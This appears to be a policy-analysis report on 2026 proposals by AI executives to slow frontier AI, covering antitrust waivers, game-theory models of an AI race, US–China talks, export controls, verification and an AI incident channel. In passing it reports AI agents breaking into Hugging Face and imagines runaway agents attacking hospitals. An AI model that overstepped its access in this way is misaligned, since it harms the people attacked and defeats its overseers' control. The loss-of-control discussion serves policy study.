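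Lawyers and commentators disagreed about how much of the plan needed a waiver. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate implied, because several existing legal routes offered some protection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), the critics went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse. The disagreement had not ended by November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could separate genuine safety agreements from harmful ones.

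Considering the two halves of Amodei's proposal separately resolves much of this disagreement. Common safety standards probably need little or no new law, but a shared limit on progress, which is the half that would slow AI down, might well need it. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies would then not need an agreement with one another. An American waiver would not bind competition authorities in Europe, where the same companies do business.

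**Coordination with authoritarian states.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with governments such as China's, "to the extent this is possible." Amodei stressed that compliance would be hard to verify. In January he had given this as a reason a slowdown could not work, but by September he was treating it as a problem to solve after the democracies had begun.

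Amodei did not insist on a strict order, but starting without China limits how long a slowdown can last. He wanted companies to gain time without giving up America's lead, so they could slow down only by about the length of that lead. The one or two extra years he hoped for roughly match the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic had said the United States and its allies could secure. If the lead turned out to be shorter, his plan would need Chinese cooperation sooner.

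### Who agreed, and to what

Altman had endorsed a slowdown before the essay appeared. On September 11 he told Fortune that OpenAI favored coordinating an industry-wide slowdown with Anthropic, SpaceX, Google DeepMind, Meta and perhaps others. He hinted that talks had begun and that an announcement might come soon. He also said that he was willing to tell investors OpenAI had put safety ahead of profit, and that the company would not go public that year, partly because of concerns about the safety of its newest models. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes the interview.

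Altman made a more definite promise in his reply to Amodei the next day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He gave no date and did not name an evaluator, but promised more details soon.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX by then owned xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that very capable AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In these remarks, Musk endorsed Amodei's argument but did not promise to admit evaluators or delay a model.

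According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that Saturday. Parekh lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who said yes, but not Bill Gates, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Agreement with an essay leaves much open to interpretation, because someone can favor pacing in principle while expecting competitors to do most of it.

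Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay, so he was objecting to the growing alarm and not to Amodei's plan. Semafor's Liz Hoffman (2026) reported in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part in a coordinated slowdown. She compared the idea to the cartel of oil-producing countries and doubted that such fierce competitors could form one. Zuckerberg's refusal put him at odds with some of his senior staff. Meta's chief scientist, a vice president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk had all signed the employees' statement in July.

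If Meta stayed out of a slowdown, it could catch up with the companies taking part. Governments could force a reluctant company to join, but Trump resisted the idea, and China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The companies' promises were much narrower than what their leaders wanted from everyone else. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would too. Both are voluntary commitments, step 3 on the five-step scale. Evaluators can observe how fast a company is moving, but their presence does not slow it down. In the essay and Altman's reply, neither man set a maximum rate of progress for his own company or named a model that it would not build. They left limits on speed to a later agreement with other companies, and they left it to governments to require companies to accept evaluators.

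At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Gibson reported that Altman also told employees the company was considering slower development. The delay was apparently short, because by September 14 a watchdog group was accusing OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law with its Astra releases. Delaying one product to fix a known problem is fairly ordinary business practice, and much less than the coordinated slowdown Altman said he wanted.

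Amodei returned to the subject in November, when Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

### Why these calls dominated the news

Executives had warned about extinction before without holding the public's attention for long. The chief executives of all three leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement, and tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but American politicians continued to debate AI mostly in terms of jobs, electricity bills, education and discrimination. In September 2026, according to Kahn, warnings from current and former employees of AI companies led the news around the world for a week.

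Kahn's explanation, which draws on a colleague's reporting about Coxon, begins with changes in what people had seen of AI. News coverage of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents had made loss of control easier to imagine. Many people had also used AI agents by then, so they knew that software could take many steps without asking permission at each one. In 2023, the public had mainly used chatbots that answered questions.

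The most plausible explanation for the week of constant coverage in September is that Coxon's warning followed an incident that seemed to illustrate it, the Hugging Face attack, and that Hubinger then confirmed the warning from inside the company. The attack cannot fully explain the coverage, because it happened in July. A resignation was not enough by itself either. Jan Leike, who led much of OpenAI's safety research and was better known than Coxon, left in May 2024 and publicly criticized the company for neglecting safety, but the story faded fairly quickly.

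Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was expected to follow at some point, so a claim that their products might kill everyone was also important business news. Critics found the timing suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive now wanted to slow.

The executives probably did not create the public's interest, because Coxon's posts had already spread widely when Altman spoke to Fortune and Amodei published his plan. Kahn describes company heads and politicians as responding to the employees' warnings. However, Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July. The news coverage may therefore have influenced the timing of their statements more than their views.

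In Kingdon's terms, the public had recognized a problem, and Amodei had a proposal ready within days. The executives turned general alarm into requests that a government could accept or refuse. Coxon's posts had given people a reason to worry about AI companies, but a legislator who wanted to act on that worry needed a specific measure to put in a bill, such as embedded evaluators.

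## The arguments from national interest and shared risk

A government considering whether to slow AI development has to ask whether a slowdown would make its own country safer. The executives who want one mostly answer that the risk is shared, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm people everywhere, whichever country built it. Each country therefore has a stake in how carefully its rivals develop AI, and might reasonably give something up in return for their restraint.

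The national interest can support either racing or restraint. On one view, a lead over China keeps the United States safe, because the leader will have better weapons, stronger cyber defenses and a richer economy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes this view, says it implies that a government should avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow everyone else's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper also judges policies by national self-interest, but concludes that racing is not in a country's interest and that a country is safer if neither side races.

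Amodei holds parts of both views. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies. But he also wants China to help slow the technology down.

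### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

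A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number, with all values between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

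Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

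When two teams are fully hostile to each other (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams are half as hostile, they choose full safety and there is no disaster.

Enmity is the part of the model that politicians can most easily change. A country has a high e if it expects that losing the race would let its rival dominate it. Trump described a contest of this kind when he said "whoever wins AI, wins," as reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

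Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two enemies in the example know their own capabilities, or both their own and each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified this result with a model in which rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn that they are close.

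### A worked example

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot make a deal. A simpler example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when two states might both hold back.

Each of two states can slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50. A catastrophe would leave both with 0.

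If there were no risk of catastrophe, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. It would get 80 instead of 60 if the other slowed down, and 50 instead of 20 if the other raced. Both would then race and get 50, although they could have had 60 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a slowdown is impossible often have something like it in mind.

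Suppose that a state racing alone has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 80 × (1 − p). If p is above 25 percent, this is less than the 60 it would get if both states slowed down, so a state that trusts its rival to slow down should do the same out of self-interest alone.

The table shows what happens if the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent when one state races and 50 percent when both do.

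| Choices | Payoffs without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 60 each | 0% | 60 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, 20 for the other | 30% | 56 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 50% | 25 each |

Joint restraint is now stable, because a state that broke away would get 56 instead of 60. Joint racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 25 by racing and only 14 by slowing down. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Joint restraint requires a good deal of trust, because slowing down is the better choice only for a state that thinks its rival is at least 73 percent likely to do the same.

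In this example, a rival's restraint is clearly worth making concessions for. A state that has slowed down gets a payoff of 60 if its rival also slows down, and 14 if the rival does not. But a racing state also gains when its rival slows down, from 25 to 56, so an executive who wants China to slow down may have no intention of doing the same.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of risk. A government that put the risk at 10 percent if one country races and 20 percent if two do would expect a payoff of 72 from racing alone and 40 from joint racing, so it would race whether or not its rival did. David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, presumably thinks the risk is low.

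Zero may also be too high a value for a catastrophe that could kill most people. If both states valued it at −60, slowing down would be slightly better even against a racing rival, with an expected payoff of −4 instead of −5. This result depends on one state's restraint lowering the risk from 50 to 30 percent. If the risk were 50 percent whenever either state raced, slowing down alone would not reduce it, however bad the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar case, in which fear of coming second drives competitors to race regardless of the size of the disaster.

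Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied a fuller version of this choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They gave racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and varied the size of the leader's advantage, the winner's gain and the severity of a catastrophe. Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. Another case, which they call Trust, resembles the one in the table. A race is most likely when the two states are nearly level, which gives some support to Amodei's wish to keep a lead.

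Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they argue that it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Companies might also restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and grows more likely as the gap widens. The only stable outcome is for the firms to race if the danger is low and to pace themselves if it is high, while at levels in between either can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and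 China.

They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest, but the teams in that model chose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond, so openness reduces the gain from trying to speed up in secret. Their newer model is the better guide here because real companies can also respond to one another. It supports letting outside evaluators see AI systems before release.

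### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei's plan allows American companies to slow down by the full length of their lead. If they were nine months ahead and gave up nine months of progress, China would catch up but not get ahead. They would keep some of their lead only if China slowed down too.

The US lead over China may also be shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Anthropic's estimate was longer, but it was for 2028.

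Sacks concluded that too much regulation could give China the lead. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same argument about the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. It warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China," as quoted by Roussel and colleagues.

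This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that also binds China or against safety work that takes a few weeks.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, doubts that China would race ahead. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) writes that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that much of their progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and he expects that they would slow down too.

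China would probably find it harder to pass the United States through distillation than to catch up. But a country that copies can still close the gap while the leader waits, and Chinese companies also do original work. In an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn that Fudan University posted online, a scholar named Cai acknowledges that Chinese models trail the best American ones. Cai warns that more pressure from Washington would turn China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a contest built around open models from many countries. China would then depend less on what American companies released.

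Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. Having the best model does not give a country the capacity to build drones, and its rival might have more robots, factories or trained engineers. He also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. On this account, a large enough lead could itself be dangerous. The warning is speculative, but Eric Schmidt and his co-authors expected rivals to respond in much the same way.

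Sacks's position is not entirely consistent. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to. If delay helps China, a voluntary delay by the two leading companies should help it too. He may have been calling their bluff, or he may object mainly to government involvement.

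### Chip limits and talks with China

In the essay that proposed global coordination, Amodei also asked the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In November he still wanted talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls."

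Anthropic has argued for these export controls for some time. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that of the factors the United States could control, access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant one that might let China close the gap. If that is right, export controls lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time for safety work. Other countries could also keep track of Chinese data centers more easily if there were fewer of them.

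Restrictions and negotiations can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc while negotiating the 1963 test ban and, in 1972, the first limits on nuclear missiles. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly as many missiles as the United States, so the missile limits did not leave it permanently behind. Under Amodei's plan, China would be asked to slow down while it was behind and the United States was trying to keep it behind.

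Chinese officials and state media objected to this. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, ABC News reported. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook." In the same newspaper, Qi cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

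Other critics said Anthropic was acting in its own commercial interest. In May, Tang and Hu (2026) made this charge about the company's plan to lock in a lead, in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) later made a similar charge. These outlets speak for a government that wants the chips, and Chinese AI companies would benefit from getting them, but their complaint about the terms of cooperation is still serious. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, from Beijing's point of view, what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

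Export controls could help by reducing what China gains from racing alone, but they could also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China by freezing it in second place. In the worked example, if China's payoff from joint restraint fell from 60 to 50 while it could still expect 56 from racing alone, it would refuse the deal or break it. The United States would then have to offer something in return, such as access to safe AI applications or a gradual easing of the controls. Neither Amodei's September essay nor its sequel makes such an offer a condition of the talks.

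Anthropic published its case for tighter controls at an unhelpful time. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) pointed out that it appeared on May 14, in the middle of Trump's visit to China. The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith.

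Chip controls and cooperation are most compatible when the cooperation requires China to give up little. For example, the two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI system while the chip controls stay in place. An agreement to slow down is much harder to combine with the controls, because both policies affect how far behind China will be.

### Can anyone check compliance?

Amodei's evaluators could show whether an American company was keeping its promises, but not what a Chinese company was doing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods that a country can use by itself from those that need the other side's agreement. The first kind includes satellites, which the superpowers used during the Cold War to count each other's missile silos. Satellites can also find large data centers, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are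 training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn that, a country would need inspectors, records that the operator could not falsify, or monitoring equipment on the chips.

Inspectors could also steal secrets. An American evaluator with employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator with the same access to Anthropic, would see much of what the developer's competitors want to know. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the foreign officials the Baruch Plan would have put in their mines and plants.

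NIPP (2026), an American defense policy think tank, made a harsher objection, arguing that China favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. It said American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compared China's expected conduct to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements.

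If this is right, the United States should sign only agreements it can verify, but it could still seek one. NIPP also argued that China favors arms control because it knows it is behind. That gives China a reason to keep an agreement that slows the leader, at least until China catches up.

Checks do not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose governments think the risk is low, so that a state racing alone expects 72, while each state gets 60 if both keep an agreement to slow down. If a state is caught cheating, a race follows and leaves both with 40. Cheating is then worse than complying if inspectors have more than about a 38 percent chance of catching it. This is again only an illustration, and it assumes that inspectors catch the cheating before the cheater has gained much. With AI, that may be difficult. A data center takes many months to build, but a better training method can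 spread through a laboratory in days, and a company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, recommends drawing on arms control to design checks that work between rivals who distrust each other. It calls for a body that includes more than democracies to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. China might trust such a body more than METR, but the body could be slow, and the United States has opposed much weaker UN arrangements.

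### Regulatory capture

Many critics focused more on the people making these arguments than on the arguments themselves. According to Constantin, Sacks said that companies should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." He also questioned METR's independence and opposed an approval process for new models. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want to win public favor and control their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

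The antitrust waiver is the best evidence for the charge. A shared limit on progress would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic was in the lead. Amodei also expects coordinated pacing to leave the companies' commercial advantage intact, so his support for it is weak evidence of how much he would give up for safety.

Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators is better evidence on the other side. The company promised to admit them before any government required it to, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with them. The evaluators could embarrass Anthropic, and admitting them does nothing obvious to keep out a small competitor. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check what it would have earned otherwise.

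Capture can also produce weak rules, which worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Sacks would instead leave discipline to product liability and the market, which would spare companies an approval process. Courts can make a company pay for a faulty product, and from December 9, 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so victims will not have to prove negligence. But liability takes effect after the harm, and it is a poor deterrent to a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue.

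### Marketing before a share sale

When an AI company warns that AI could take over the internet, it also tells investors that its product is extremely powerful. Anthropic filed a draft for a share offering in early June, the same month Amodei published his call for mandatory tests, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September, Karpf noted, the company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

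The timing fits a sincere warning as well as it fits the charge, because the Hugging Face attack and faster AI progress came in the same months. Amodei's concern is also much older than the share sale. He was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and signed the statement on extinction in 2023. A call for slower development could also put off investors, who were buying shares in a company that expected to grow very quickly. The charge is weaker still for OpenAI, which said in September that it would not go public that year.

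Karpf's main objection is that Amodei should not set the industry's pace, even if his concern is genuine, because nobody should trust one executive with so much power. That is a reason for governments to set the rules, which Amodei also wants for part of his plan.

### Shutting out open models

In July, Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to get rid of competition from open models. He objected to labeling Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property, which he said would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He cited as examples the startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and trained it further on their own data (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

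Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models, and a company that can run a good open model on its own computers may not need to pay for Claude. But in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, ABC News reported. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

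Safety is also a reason to treat the most capable open models differently. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. This is equally true of American and Chinese models, so a rule based on dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than one based on country of origin. It would also leave companies like Cursor free to build on less dangerous models.

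### Why a self-interested speaker may still be right

Advocates of an AI race have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, urged the United States to beat its adversaries. Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Hyams calls the argument about racing China "a self-serving con," but he sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI regulation. Few people in this debate have no financial or political stake, so having one isn't enough reason to dismiss an argument.

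A speaker's motive affects how much to trust claims about things only the speaker knows, such as how quickly an unreleased model is improving, but not whether the chance of catastrophe is above 25 percent or whether a satellite can find a data center. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, but its position by 1988, that the world should stop making the most damaging ones, was still right.

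Governments can also accept only part of what an executive asks for. They could require evaluators at every frontier company, pay the evaluators from public funds and refuse the antitrust waiver. Anthropic would then face the scrutiny it says the industry needs, but would not have permission to agree on limits with its competitors.

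## How governments responded, May to September 2026

Much of what governments agreed in late September began before Altman and Amodei asked for a slowdown that month. Trump and Xi decided in May to start talks on AI. In June the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models and forced two of them off the market. These actions were not the slowdown the executives wanted.

### The Beijing summit

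Trump visited China from May 13 to 15, the first American president to do so in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI issues more pragmatic. The American government gave these issues less prominence, presenting the visit in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) mainly as gains for American workers, farmers and industry.

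The two leaders nevertheless agreed to launch talks between their governments on AI safety, following the single round that Biden's officials had held in Geneva in 2024. By July 21, the talks were planned for shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters.

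The American and Chinese governments had their own reasons to talk. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), the Chinese government wanted to prolong the trade war truce and put off new tariffs and export controls. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

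According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, particularly after 28 countries joined China in AI partnerships in July. But Trump had agreed to the talks two months earlier, which counts against this explanation.

### The June order and the models it followed

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, without a public ceremony. It created a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release, a cybersecurity clearinghouse, and new instructions for defending federal agencies. PPC Land (2026) called this a full circle, since Trump had abolished Biden's reporting rules 17 months earlier. Biden's rules, however, had been compulsory. Amodei welcomed the order.

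The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic therefore had a large influence on American policy that spring, but mostly by building a model that alarmed officials. ChatGPT had a similar effect on the Biden administration in 2023.

OpenAI's written proposal came too late to have shaped the order. The company published its plan for federal regulation within a day of the signing, according to Khan's (2026) analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn several existing and pending state laws into a national framework, an approach it called "reverse federalism." Altman met congressional leaders the same week, and two House members, one from each party, had their own draft bill. Altman may have made similar points to the White House in private, but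 the published plan is not evidence that he did.

The administration's strongest action that month was to place binding export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return. Forlini (2026) reported this in Fortune, adding that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July. The Center for American Progress called the use of export controls unprecedented and argued that, together with the order, it amounted to licensing in practice.

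The export controls reached step 4 on the five-step scale. They also show that an administration opposed to AI regulation would block a product when it saw a specific threat to national security. The power to block a product resembled the one Amodei asked for in his June essay, but export law does not provide the outside testing body or the protections against political favoritism that he wanted.

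On August 4 the White House went over its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Keeping the framework secret may stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also prevents other countries from using the same tests and comparing results, as Altman wanted them to.

### The week before Xi's visit

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September 12 essay two days after it appeared, with a remark about fearmongering and vicious competition. Trump called those who wanted restrictions on AI "a sick conspiracy."

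Few observers expected a slowdown. Hoffman had already called a cartel of AI companies unlikely, and several Chinese commentators followed by Asia Times expected Washington to tighten its technology controls. But many expected AI risk, a more modest topic than a slowdown, to be near the top of the summit agenda.

Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend of September 19 and 20 to prepare for the summit. He concentrated on a smaller goal, setting up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

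Two or three days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said afterward that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. The offer to China could fit this position, because a telephone line between two capitals needs no international body and gives no other country a say in what American companies do.

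### The Security Council meeting

France held the UN Security Council's rotating presidency in September and called the meeting of September 23. *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French government note prepared for the meeting named two subjects, malicious use of AI and loss of control over advanced models. Both were prominent in the executives' warnings. But governments had listed loss of control in the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, so France could have chosen that subject without Amodei or Altman suggesting it.

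The unusual list of speakers included Altman, whose company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face. Amodei was due to speak remotely. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had also been invited to make statements.

The Security Council gave the executives a prominent place to speak. Unlike the General Assembly, it can impose legal duties on every UN member, but decisions are hard to get there because the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Trump had made his position clear the day before.

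The governments that responded most warmly had the least power over frontier AI. Britain's foreign secretary endorsed the executives' warning, but nearly all the companies concerned are American or Chinese. Reluctant governments could also cite Yoshua Bengio's objection that the companies could slow down by themselves, and argue that the executives should do so before governments took on a difficult negotiation.

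China was uneasy about AI before the executives began campaigning on it at the Council. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's representative said the technology must not become a "runaway horse." Chinese officials were therefore able to reject Amodei's plan while agreeing with him about part of the danger.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. On the second day he told Trump that their countries should "strengthen cooperation" on AI, according to Human Events' *Xi tells Trump US, China should ‘strengthen cooperation’ on AI* (2026). He also said the technology had to develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance."

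The White House published its account of the outcome, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Both accounts contain the same two agreements on AI. The countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," and they agreed to create a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

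The American and Chinese versions of these few lines differ slightly. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese promised it "in November 2026." AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list.

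The dialogue is a step 2 result because it gives AI a regular place on an official agenda. The promise to create a channel is a step 3 result. Neither text is a treaty, and neither mentions inspections, limits on AI development or a penalty for failing to report an incident.

After the summit, Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, they had scorned Amodei's plan for coordination. The most likely reason for the difference is that his plan would have combined coordination with tighter chip controls, while the summit text included no concessions from China.

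### How the incident channel is meant to work

The governments did not define what counted as an incident or specify what each would have to tell the other. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It let each leader explain what his forces were doing before the other side assumed the worst.

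An AI channel could do the same. If agents running on Chinese servers began attacking American hospitals, for example, Washington would need to know quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its software. A prompt message might prevent retaliation for an accident and, if it included technical details, help the other government block the agents.

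However, leaders in 1963 commanded their own missiles, while most frontier models belong to companies, so a government may not know about an incident in time to report it. California gives companies 15 days to report incidents, so an attack like the five-day one on Hugging Face could end before the state had to be told. For the channel to be useful, each government would need to learn of incidents from its own companies within hours.

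Each side also has a reason not to warn the other, because a warning about a runaway model would reveal that the model exists, what it can do and where its operator's security is weak. Former American officials had recommended the talks partly because the talks would expose Chinese vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials presumably realize this. They may also doubt a warning from Washington, since a government could launch a cyberattack on purpose and call it an accident.

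Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's mid-November announcement that the dialogue had begun. The two governments were still developing the channel, which EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described as intended for serious incidents involving either country's own models.

### The White House accord

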